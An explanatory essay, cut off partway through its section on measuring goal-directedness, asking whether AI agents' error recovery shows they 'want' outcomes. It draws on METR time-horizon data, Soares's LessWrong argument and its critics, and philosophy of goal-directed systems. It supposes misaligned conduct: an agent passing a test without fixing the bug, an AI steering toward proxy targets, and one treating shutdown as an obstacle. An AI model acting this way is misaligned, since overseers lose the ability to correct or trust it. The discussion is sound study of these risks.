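# Error recovery in AI agents as evidence that they steer toward outcomes

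## Longer tasks and two ways to finish them

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) running in a loop. The model acts on an environment, such as the files on a computer, receives the result and acts again. An agent recovers from an error when it takes a wrong step that threatens its task and its own later steps remove the threat. Error recovery matters more now because agents finish much longer tasks. The best language models could manage work that takes a person a couple of seconds in 2019, and by late 2026 the best agents were finishing work that takes about a week.

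AI agents could have become able to finish longer tasks by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of the mistakes they make. Anyone who builds agents would like to know how much each contributed. The answer also bears on the older question of whether a system that can finish long tasks must behave as if it wants to finish them.

### An agent at work

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix an online shop whose invoices print the day and month in the wrong order. The model reasons in writing that date code is usually in a file of shared helper functions, then writes a command to open that file. Software around the model runs the command and returns the file's contents. The model rewrites the date function in that file and runs the shop's automatic tests. The invoice test still fails, and the error message names a different file, which has its own date function. So the model undoes its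 first edit, corrects the function in the second file and runs the tests again, and this time they pass.

Each turn of this loop is a *step*, which consists of a thought, an action and the resulting observation. The whole attempt is a *run* (also called a "trajectory" or "trace"). A second run on a fresh copy of the shop might go straight to the right file, because a model's output varies between runs.

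The software around the model, called the *scaffold*, supplies the tools, which here let the model open files and run tests. It also controls how much of the earlier text the model still sees and keeps the loop going until the agent finishes or hits a limit. An agent is the model and the scaffold together, and a poor scaffold can make a mistake very hard to repair. If this scaffold had returned only the first line of the test output, the model might never have seen the name of the second file.

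### Measuring tasks in human time

The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can finish is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time humans take to do the tasks that an agent completes half the time. Estimating it requires some human labor, many agent runs and a curve fitted to the results.

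Kwa and colleagues first assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer tasks takes eight hours and involves making a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster. Skilled professionals with around five years' experience attempted most of the tasks against the clock, making more than 800 attempts over 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempt times, a kind of average that limits the effect of one very slow person. The team had no human timings for 21 tasks, so it used researchers' estimates.

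Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and the team scored every run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, they set a passing threshold meant to represent human performance.

The last stage was to fit, for each agent, a curve relating its chance of success to the length of the task:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task, and t is the task's length in human time. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half. The values of h and β are fitted to the agent's passes and fails. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

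Kwa and colleagues found that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time. With natural logarithms, a β of about 0.86 gives a fivefold gap. An agent with that β and a 50% horizon of 110 minutes would succeed 80% of the time on 22-minute tasks and 20% of the time on tasks of a little over nine hours. The 50% horizon is therefore much longer than the tasks anyone could rely on the agent to finish.

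A model with a 50% time horizon of a given length can succeed consistently on some tasks of about that length and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. GPT-5's horizon was then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

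METR explains on the same page that a "time horizon" measures the difficulty of a task in human time, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer, so a thousand separate one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem and makes sense only in light of what came before. In work like that, an early mistake can cause problems many steps later.

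The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises fairly steadily outside that range. So going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

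### The trend, and the sixteen-hour ceiling

On the original tasks, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, over that period, and saw signs of a faster pace since 2024.

METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports time horizons on the new suite of 121 minutes for o3 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. Weeks later, the next model, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, had forecast in January that the record would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra judged that forecast much too conservative.

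Cotra also declined, with good reason, to take the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR needs a good number of tasks that an agent fails in order to estimate the length at which it succeeds half the time, and the suite had few left. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer. METR had measured human times for only five of those, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The next month METR (2026) ran a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do.

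METR responded with new measurements on November 20, 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The current values come from the technology press: Faisal (2026), citing The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

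The rate of growth looks more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. "About a week" might therefore mean two days or more than two weeks, but an error of that size would not undermine the claim that agents finish far longer tasks than they did in 2025.

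The trend is specific to tasks that a computer can score, and models do worse on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, though the newest models came closer than those from a year earlier.

### Fewer errors or more repairs

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the March 2025 paper in which METR introduced the time horizon, remarks that agents seem to have more trouble stringing many steps together than completing single steps. This is roughly what one would expect if each step carries some risk of a mistake. A longer task has more steps and therefore more chances for a mistake, so an agent that is good at every individual step may still rarely reach the end.

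One way for an agent to finish long tasks more often is to make fewer errors per step. Such an agent would fix the shop's invoices by opening the right file first. It would finish a task a hundred times as long because serious errors had become rare enough that many runs contained none. It might be unable to recover from a mistake, but this would rarely show because it would rarely make one.

The other way to finish longer tasks is to get better at correcting errors. An agent that improves this way opens the wrong file about as often as its predecessors did, but it reads the failing test, works out where it went wrong and corrects the mistake. On a week-long task, it might make dozens of errors and still deliver working code.

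The time horizon does not distinguish between these two agents. METR's scoring records only whether a run ended in success, so a run that went wrong at the second step and recovered by the sixth counts the same as one that never went wrong. Any mixture of the two improvements could produce the same curve with the same h. The two probably occur together, since a model that reasons better about code should be less likely to edit the wrong file and also quicker to understand why the test failed. Kwa and colleagues name both greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes among the main drivers of the trend, based on reading about sixty failed runs, but they don't say how much each contributed.

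These tasks have results that can be checked, which matters because the agent in the shop recovered when it saw a test fail. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to find the relevant information themselves. An agent could be very good at repairing errors when its environment makes them obvious and poor at it otherwise. We would learn little about the second situation from a horizon measured mostly on well-specified software tasks.

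Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues that long tasks require a system that keeps returning to its target despite obstacles. He says such a system "wants" the target in a purely behavioral sense, without making any claim about its internal workings. If agents now finish week-long tasks mainly because they seldom make mistakes, their success is little evidence of whether they would return to the target after being diverted from it. But if they finish by repeatedly going wrong and recovering, their ordinary working behavior starts to look like what Soares describes.

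## The argument that success at long tasks implies wanting

Soares made this argument in November 2023 in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Some people were pointing out that language models were becoming capable without seeming to want anything, and asking when those who had expected goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares replied that the same models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that this weakness and their apparent lack of wants were more or less the same fact. He argued that an AI that became good at long tasks would also start to behave as though it wanted things.

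The reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody can fully foresee.
2. To succeed at such tasks reliably, a system has to keep finding ways past the obstacles and keep heading back toward the same target.
3. Heading back toward the same target whatever gets in the way is what it means to want that target, in the behaviorist sense.
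4. So wanting and the ability to do long tasks rise together.

Soares counts a system as wanting an outcome, in a purely behavioral sense, if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles.

Soares's first example is a good chess program. It can win however its opponent moves, which means it can steer the board toward checkmate, so it plays as though checkmate were its goal. The second example, adapted from a remark by Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a blender. An ordinary blender blends apples only if someone sets everything up for it, and nobody thinks it wants to. But if a blender full of oranges spat them out, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might well start talking about its goals, because it would end up blending apples from almost anywhere in the kitchen.

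A commenter on LessWrong objected that a chess program does nothing to stop you if you flip over the board, swap the pieces or refuse to make its moves. If such a program counts as wanting to win, the commenter argued, then knowing that an AI wants something doesn't help us predict how it will behave in the real world. If it doesn't count, an AI can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

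It is better to treat wanting as a matter of degree, as Soares does, and ask which obstacles a given system can get past. The chess program can handle any legal move and nothing else. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (Gillen and Barnett, 2024) gives a longer version of the argument, using the example of a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but not from a fall. Saying that an agent "wants" to fix a bug therefore tells us little until we know which obstacles it can overcome. For example, an agent that always recovers from a failed test might be unable to continue when the documentation is wrong.

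### Do long tasks hold surprises?

The premise about unforeseen obstacles is weakest for tasks that are long only because there is a lot to do. One of Soares's examples of a long task was writing a book series with plenty of foreshadowing. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, didn't see why this was hard, since a writer, human or AI, can decide what will happen, note it, and plant hints while writing. Another commenter accepted Soares's point for planning, where unexpected things keep happening, but was less sure about design work.

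Gillen and Barnett avoid this problem by restricting their argument to projects on the scale of curing cancer or building the first atomic bomb. On such projects we can describe the result we want but not the steps that lead to it. They compare giving a cook exact instructions for a cake with asking for a cake and letting the cook work out how to make it. In such research, each discovery changes what to do next, so the obstacles are new as well as numerous. Restricting the argument this way makes the premise much easier to defend, though it covers far fewer tasks.

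METR's tasks require more than repetition, but a well-specified software task probably involves fewer surprises than cancer research does. A longer time horizon is some evidence that an agent overcomes more obstacles, though weaker evidence than a count of the obstacles would be.

### Planning ahead instead of adapting

A commenter, quoting an earlier reply by Soares, argued that the world is too large and chaotic for a system to plan everything at the start and never need to reorient, because the plan would need a response to everything that might happen. If a project has twenty stages and each can turn out in three ways, a complete plan would have to cover about 3.5 billion possible histories (3^20), though the project will follow only one of them. Waiting to see what happens takes far less planning. Even in chess, nobody could build a program that lists all its moves before the game begins.

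Gillen and Barnett make the same point about the computation required. They also argue that memorizing a response to every known obstacle doesn't help a system when a new kind appears, while a system that keeps track of the outcome it is pursuing can at least try to work out a response.

This argument is strong against fixed plans but weaker against a system that can foresee obstacles and choose a route with few of them. A commenter, Linch, raised the possibility of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. If asked for a fusion power plant, a good oracle might supply the design, a way to get the materials and project management advice without wanting anything.

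Thomas Kwa, later the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, replied that an oracle this good would have to anticipate obstacles and revise its plans at least as well as an agent does, because it can't observe and adapt. It might do the same kind of thinking inside something like a simulation. Kwa therefore doubted that wanting in the behaviorist sense was the right property to worry about, since that property depends on how an AI is connected to the world rather than on how it thinks.

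Kwa's reply is a good reason to remain cautious about oracles, but it also implies that wanting is harder to detect by watching for recovery. If the oracle deals with every obstacle in advance, an observer sees a plan that works and no reorienting. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's later book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), has a broader definition. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, an AI that wants things steers reliably toward certain outcomes by anticipating obstacles as well as by adapting to change. This is a more sensible account of skilled action than one that ignores foresight, but it is harder to test, because an agent that foresaw everything would count as wanting things even though it never needed to recover.

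### A model that only answers "what should I do next?"

Christiano's main objection in the comments was that a model that gives advice may be very good at answering "Which action would get the most X?" without wanting X. Christiano suggested asking it the same question about Y. If it still steers toward X, it wants X, but if it answers just as well about Y, it may only be good at working out which actions lead to which consequences.

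Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, saw no reason why asking a model repeatedly should be very different from asking it once. Asking repeatedly is more or less how an AI agent works. After each test in the online shop, the scaffold in effect asks the model what to do next, and the model may be trying only to give a good answer.

Greenblatt imagined training an AI to pursue a six-month objective by having a human review an hour of its work at a time and rate how much each action seems likely to help. Such an AI might come to want the reviewer's approval of its next action, or some other stand-in for the objective, without caring about the outcome after six months. Greenblatt thought companies often work like this, with a manager directing short-sighted employees toward a long-term goal. Another commenter replied that this works in companies only because everyone in the chain wants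 something, since employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. Greenblatt agreed that the people in the chain had wants but doubted that those wants had to be long-term, and thought the difference mattered a great deal for how dangerous an AI would be.

In the most useful reply, a commenter suggested drawing a box around whatever one wants to study. A box around the model and its scaffold could contain a system that wants things, even if the model alone wants nothing. Soares's definition applies to whatever brings about the outcome, which in the shop is the whole agent. If the agent gets the invoices fixed no matter what goes wrong, it wants them fixed in this sense, even if the model inside it only answers questions. But then the agent's recoveries are poor evidence of what the same model would pursue in a different scaffold.

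### Wants that come from a prompt

Christiano agreed that language-model agents already steered around obstacles when people asked them to. But he objected that Soares had chosen a definition of wanting that made the claim easy to defend, then drawn a much more alarming conclusion from it. If wanting X just means finding ways to get X when someone asks for X, then you can change what the AI wants by typing something else. The usual arguments about AI risk rely on a stronger sense of wanting, in which people can't control or test what an AI wants. Christiano called moving from one meaning to the other "a sleight of hand".

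Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who largely sided with Soares, answered that a want that comes from a prompt is still a want. He noted that Soares had claimed in his title only a correlation with wanting, not with hidden, uncontrollable wanting. Kokotajlo argued that people should first establish that long tasks go with wanting, and then ask whether the wants of future systems will be visible and controllable. Greenblatt said that in that case it would be better to show people examples of agents achieving goals and point out how frightening this would become if their goals conflicted with ours. Kokotajlo replied that he already gave almost exactly that pitch.

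Kokotajlo is right about the meaning of "wanting", since Soares's definition doesn't mention where a target comes from. A plumber who works around every obstacle to fix your boiler wants to fix it, in the behaviorist sense, even though the goal came from you. But Christiano is right about what follows from the definition. You can still send the plumber home, and nothing in the definition implies otherwise. In the same thread, Jonathan Paulson similarly distinguished being able to pursue goals from having a goal. An assistant that does what people ask may pursue many goals in a day without any larger plan of its own.

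The computer scientist Lance Fortnow objects to saying that AIs want things at all. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Fortnow argues that a computer only follows its instructions, however complex the results, and that goal-directed behavior in an AI is a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency. This is a poor objection to Soares's post, which made no claim about independent agency. As readers of Fortnow's blog suggested, the argument might also rule out human wants, since brains may do nothing but compute too. Fortnow makes a better point about the book, close to Christiano's complaint. The book starts by treating talk of AI wants as a useful way to reason and, in Fortnow's reading, goes on to treat the wants as real.

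### Length or general ability

Christiano expected more powerful AI to want more things, but thought Soares had overstated the connection between wanting and long tasks. He thought the systems most likely to want something are those that get high reward in training across a wide variety of situations. They might come to want reward itself, or something that reliably goes along with it. He expected this tendency to grow as models become more competent, on short tasks as well as long ones.

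Soares's wording is open to this criticism. He qualifies his premises with words like "probably" and "pretty likely", yet he says it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for an AI to succeed at long tasks without wanting things. Premises that are only probable can't establish a contradiction. Kokotajlo doubted that Soares held so strong a view, and Christiano responded by quoting Soares's sentence about a contradiction.

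One commenter defended the argument more modestly, treating the ability to do long tasks as a rough proxy for the strength of a system's wants. The proxy is imperfect because some long tasks have few obstacles and some short ones have many. Commercial training is another reason to expect long-task ability and strong wants to go together. A company that wants a drug designed or a large program rewritten will probably reward perseverance, whether or not it means to. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, another page of the book's supplement, notes that companies have already retrained AIs that seemed lazy to make them push harder.

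### Steering toward something else

Soares separately claims, with even less argument by his own account, that the target an AI keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained it on or the one its users asked for. His example is human evolution. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and satisfying those wants usually led to more descendants. Aliens watching them might have concluded that humans were trying to pass on as many genes as possible. Then humans invented birth control, which showed that they had been pursuing something else.

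Soares thinks an AI's target will probably be a tangled mix of things that correlated with success in training. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also from the supplement, predicts that an AI will steer toward something that seems weird and pointless to us. If that happened, an AI good at getting past obstacles might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

The argument about long tasks supports the idea that a capable agent keeps returning to some target. It could be right even if that target were always exactly what the user asked for, so the preceding claims don't follow from it. A successful recovery often doesn't show which target the agent has, because it fits several. When the agent in the shop undoes its first edit and corrects the right file, it might be steering toward correct invoices or toward a passing test. These targets differ in practice only if the test is faulty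 or the agent finds a way to pass it without fixing anything.

### A definition or a prediction?

Soares writes that the connection between succeeding at long tasks and wanting seems "almost tautological". If it were true by definition, no finding about AI agents, including how they recover from errors, could count for or against it.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, asked for falsifiable predictions and saw no reason to accept the theory without them. Turner predicted that AIs would be able to do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without having goals that carry over from one situation to another. The same exchange included a more exact forecast, made with 70% confidence, that by December 1, 2025, AIs would write novels that won at least half of blind comparisons with random novels from an American bookstore. A further prediction was that, if this happened, an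 AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could probably write such novels.

Others objected that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like", the property in dispute. One thought that measuring it precisely would take many scientific insights. That seems too pessimistic, because researchers can easily put an obstacle in an agent's way and see whether it still finishes the job, even if it is hard to decide whether the agent is a tool.

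Another commenter observed that, with enough ingenuity, one can describe any sequence of behavior as the pursuit of some goal. This is a problem if we look at only a single run. If an agent strays from its task and deletes a folder, we could say it wanted to delete the folder all along. Soares's definition avoids the problem because it requires a system to reach the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, which most systems don't do. Under this definition, one impressive recovery is therefore only weak evidence of wanting.

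Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, reviewed the post for LessWrong's selection of the best posts of 2023. He took its main insight to be that people worried about AI are relieved that language models don't try hard to achieve long-term goals, while investors who hope for an AI that can run a company are disappointed by the same fact. Solving the investors' problem therefore makes the other group's problem worse. Byrnes thought this was correct and important but not at all new. He voted strongly against including the post, partly because he found it unclear about what it was arguing for and thought it ignored the real reasons for hope. For example, an AI might want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and might choose integrity when the two conflict. Developers might give an AI wants that don't lead it to turn on people in unfamiliar situations. Or people could keep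 humans in the loop and decline to build AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own.

Byrnes's summary works for long tasks as Soares imagines them, full of surprises that a system has to overcome, but not for measured time horizons, because an agent that met no obstacles can have the same time horizon as one that overcame many. The premise about what wanting means is a definition, but the argument also makes two empirical claims, that long tasks contain many unforeseen obstacles and that agents succeed by getting past them and returning to the target.

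### What the argument predicts about recovery

Soares writes mostly about obstacles, which come from outside the agent, while recovery concerns the agent's own errors. "Setback" is a convenient word for both. The argument should still apply to errors. Once the agent in the shop has edited the wrong file, it faces a slightly broken shop, and a system that can reach its target from many starting points should be able to reach it from there. Errors pose an added difficulty, because the agent may still hold the false belief that caused the wrong step. If it believes it edited the right file, it has no reason to look for another.

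Agents with longer horizons should overcome more kinds of setback, including misleading documents, missing tools and their own mistaken assumptions as well as failed tests. They should also overcome some kinds that their training didn't include. If horizons grew tenfold while agents still recovered from only the same few kinds of setback, that would count against this claim.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* already offers a model for such a test. It used small artificial tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability to predict how well agents do on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. In preliminary results, scores on a simple adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores (1 would be perfect). Soares would expect this, but so would Christiano, since models with greater general ability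 should do better on both. To support Soares's view over Christiano's, a study would have to show that recovery improves with horizon among agents of similar general ability.

*After a setback, agents should return to the same target.* The kind of setback shouldn't matter, and agents with longer horizons should do this more consistently. It would count against the prediction if agents often gave up, drifted onto another problem or settled for an easier version of the task, with a different substitute each time, and if more capable agents did so just as often. An agent that always went back to making the test pass, even if that left the invoices wrong, would still be returning reliably to a target, though not the one its user had in mind, as we would expect from Soares's separate claim. Christiano's test is to give the agent a new prompt and see whether the target changes. If it does, the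 agent still wants things in the behaviorist sense, but its user decides what it wants.

*Much of agents' success on long tasks should depend on recovering from setbacks.* Suppose an agent attempts a hundred week-long tasks and finishes fifty. If forty-five of those fifty runs contained a setback that would have caused failure if left alone, the agent depends heavily on recovery. If only five did, it mostly succeeds without running into such setbacks. The prediction would be wrong if most successful long runs contained no serious setbacks, or if preventing agents from repairing problems barely lowered their success rate. Someone who prefers the broader 2025 definition could reply that the agent anticipated problems and avoided them, but they would need evidence that it did, because a run without setbacks looks the same if the task was simply easy.

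## Steering toward an outcome as persistence under disturbance

Since the 1940s, engineers and philosophers have tried to say what makes a system goal-directed without mentioning its thoughts or feelings, and Soares's definition of wanting belongs to this tradition. Most of their answers rest on the observation that a goal-directed system still tends to end up in the same place if you knock it off course. The counterexamples to this idea are just as old, and anyone who makes a claim about what AI agents are steering toward has to address them too.

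### Torpedoes and margins of error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behavior as closing a gap. The resulting paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), examines machines and animals only from the outside, comparing their inputs with their outputs.

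The central idea is negative feedback, in which a system's distance from its goal controls what it does next. A target-seeking torpedo works this way. If the target ship turns, the torpedo steers according to how far off course it now is. A clock doesn't qualify, because it isn't moving toward any final state. A gun doesn't qualify either, because its mechanism doesn't involve hitting a particular target, even if its owner intends to hit one.

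Feedback can also make errors grow. If a machine that follows a moving light overshoots badly, it gets a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further the other way, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

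The paper is less clear about behavior that isn't corrected along the way. It suggests that all purposeful behavior may need negative feedback, yet its own classification includes purposeful behavior without it. A snake, for example, may strike at a frog too fast for its eyes to guide the movement. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be. The better the cat predicts, the less it has to correct, which raises the same difficulty that the oracle with a perfect plan posed for Soares.

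### Plasticity and persistence

The philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s using two terms from earlier work in biology. Behavior is *plastic* if it can reach the same goal by different routes or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if it adjusts when something threatens to prevent the goal. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes Nagel's favorite example, the water content of a mammal's blood. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, keeping it at about 90% water whether the animal has been drinking or sweating.

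Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) sets out Nagel's more formal version. Suppose a system is in its goal state, G, and one of its parts changes in a way that would take the system out of G if everything else stayed the same. Nagel called this change a primary variation. If the other parts then change so that the system stays in G or heads back to it, the system is "directively organized" toward G.

The condition that everything else stays the same is important because a test for persistence needs a disturbance that would have caused failure if the system had done nothing about it. A boulder stays put in a breeze, but the breeze was too weak to move it, so the boulder hasn't compensated for anything.

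Nagel didn't say how many disturbances a system must overcome, because he thought directive organization came in degrees. We can test a system without knowing how it works inside by putting it in different situations and seeing where it ends up.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl meets the definition, because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns there when pushed in any direction. A pendulum behaves in much the same way. Nagel admitted that, without some further condition, the definition would cover "well nigh all processes" and so would be useless.

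He also required that the variables involved be independent of one another. In a steam engine, a Watt governor has spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up, which reduces the flow of steam. The engine's speed and the spread of the arms depend on each other only because someone connected them. If the governor is disconnected, any speed is compatible with any spread. The marble doesn't meet this condition, because the force that brings it back follows directly from the laws of motion and its position in the bowl.

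Bedau shows that this condition is hard to make precise. If it requires two independent forces that restore the system to its goal, a pendulum with a steel bob qualifies once we put a magnet under it, because gravity and magnetism then both pull the bob back. But surely nobody thinks the magnet gave the pendulum a goal. If the condition instead requires the system's structure to be responsible for the correction, the marble qualifies after all, because it stops returning once we smash the bowl.

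Bedau's own solution is to require that goal-directed behavior be good for something or someone. If a marble and bowl served as an animal's organ of balance, the marble would be part of a goal-directed system, though its physics would be unchanged. This requirement fits how we talk about organs and tools, but it works poorly for worries about AI. Soares fears a system that steers reliably toward something worthless to everyone, and a definition that required the outcome to have value might exclude that system.

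It seems better to accept the marble as a very weak case of goal-directedness, an option that Tugby also considers. The marble can recover from a push but can't get past a pencil lying across its path. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives another reason not to insist on a sharp boundary. He doubts that goal-directedness is an objective property marking out a natural kind, as both sides of the old debate assumed, and notes that biologists seldom use the term. There may be no answer to whether a marble "really" has a goal, but we can still find out which disturbances it overcomes.

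### What a thermostat keeps constant

The thermostat is harder to exclude than the marble because it has a sensor and a true feedback loop. The early theorists were happy to include it. Under a purely behavioral definition, a thermostat can have a goal without having a mind, though this seems odd.

When two outcomes usually occur together, we can tell which one a system steers toward only if something separates them. A thermostat, for example, normally keeps both its sensor and the room warm. But if there is a hot lamp beside it in winter, the heating stays off while the room gets cold, which shows that the thermostat was keeping its sensor warm all along.

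The philosopher Larry Wright made a similar point about freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water each day. He said that experiments with artificial light could show that their goal is a constant level of light, even if they benefit from something that usually goes with it. Wright thought the benefit was oxygen. Okasha says it is probably avoiding predators, but agrees that the goal and the benefit can differ.

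### Goals that nobody reaches

A missile chasing a decoy seems goal-directed, and so do scientists who spend years looking for an element that doesn't exist, but neither ever reaches the goal, let alone by several routes. It can also be unclear what the goal was. Tugby gives the example of a baby who cries at night while his parents sleep through it. He may have wanted milk, a cuddle or someone to play with.

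It is hard to define a goal by what an agent would have done in other circumstances without already relying on the idea of a goal. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at a door that never opens. On this definition, leaving was the dog's goal because it would have left if the door had opened. But the dog might have felt freezing air on its nose and decided to stay, even though it had been trying to get out. Adding "provided its goal didn't change" would handle this case, but it would make the definition circular.

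Another answer is that the system contains a representation of its goal, such as the setting on a thermostat's dial. Critics object that a thermostat can't represent anything to itself, because it has nothing like a mind.

The circularity in the first answer is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants to define goals in other terms, but it matters less to someone who wants to know how an AI agent behaves. Nobody can rerun the dog's afternoon with the door open, whereas a researcher can often restore an agent's files and earlier text, remove an obstacle and run the agent again many times.

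Persistence should allow for giving up. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, count "coherent abandonment" as one proper way for goal-directed behavior to end. Scientists looking for an element that doesn't exist should eventually give up, and we wouldn't conclude that they had never been looking for it.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint revived the idea for AI safety in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way. A team building a house is an example, because if someone removes a few walls, the builders will put them back. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because if a nudge changes its orbit, it doesn't return to the original one.

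Flint's main worked example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate, x = 1, and repeatedly applies this rule:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

4x(x² − 2) is the slope of (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2. The first update takes x from 1 to 1.004, and x keeps rising until it is extremely close to 1.41421. If we interrupt the program and change x to 3, the next update gives 3 − 0.001 × 84, or 2.916, and x falls until it reaches the same answer. Overwriting a variable would make most programs crash or give a wrong result, but this one only takes a different number of steps.

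The target set here is the single state x = √2, and the disturbance is our change to x. With this step size, the basin is much smaller than the one Flint gives, which is every number that the computer can store. The program returns to √2 from any value between 0 and about 15.8. If we change x to −1, it settles on −√2 instead. If we change it to 100, the next value is about −3,899 and the estimates then grow without limit. So even a system this simple recovers from only some disturbances, and we can miss that limit if we test only small ones.

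The definition treats the builders and the house as one system, whereas Nagel's successors often looked for a special mechanism inside the system. The definition also includes the marble. Flint addresses this by comparing a ball in a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose job is to get it to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier that gravity alone can't get it past. Both systems have the same target, but the one with the robot is robust to many more disturbances.

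A program that looked up √2 in a table would not be an optimizing system, however accurate it was, because it would not correct its answer if we overwrote it with a wrong one. The definition requires a system to be able to return to a result after a disturbance, which is different from being able to produce that result.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from a different idea, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can credit a system with goals to the extent that this helps us predict it. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares two predictions of a system's choices. One assumes that the system is pursuing a certain goal with some degree of skill, and the other assumes that it chooses at random. MEG is the amount by which the first does better:

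MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

π is the system's actual behavior, and U is the supposed goal, written as a value for each outcome. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information it depends on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π. π* is a model of something pursuing U. For every possible level of success, there is a model that reaches that level while otherwise acting as randomly as possible, and the formula uses the one that best predicts the system.

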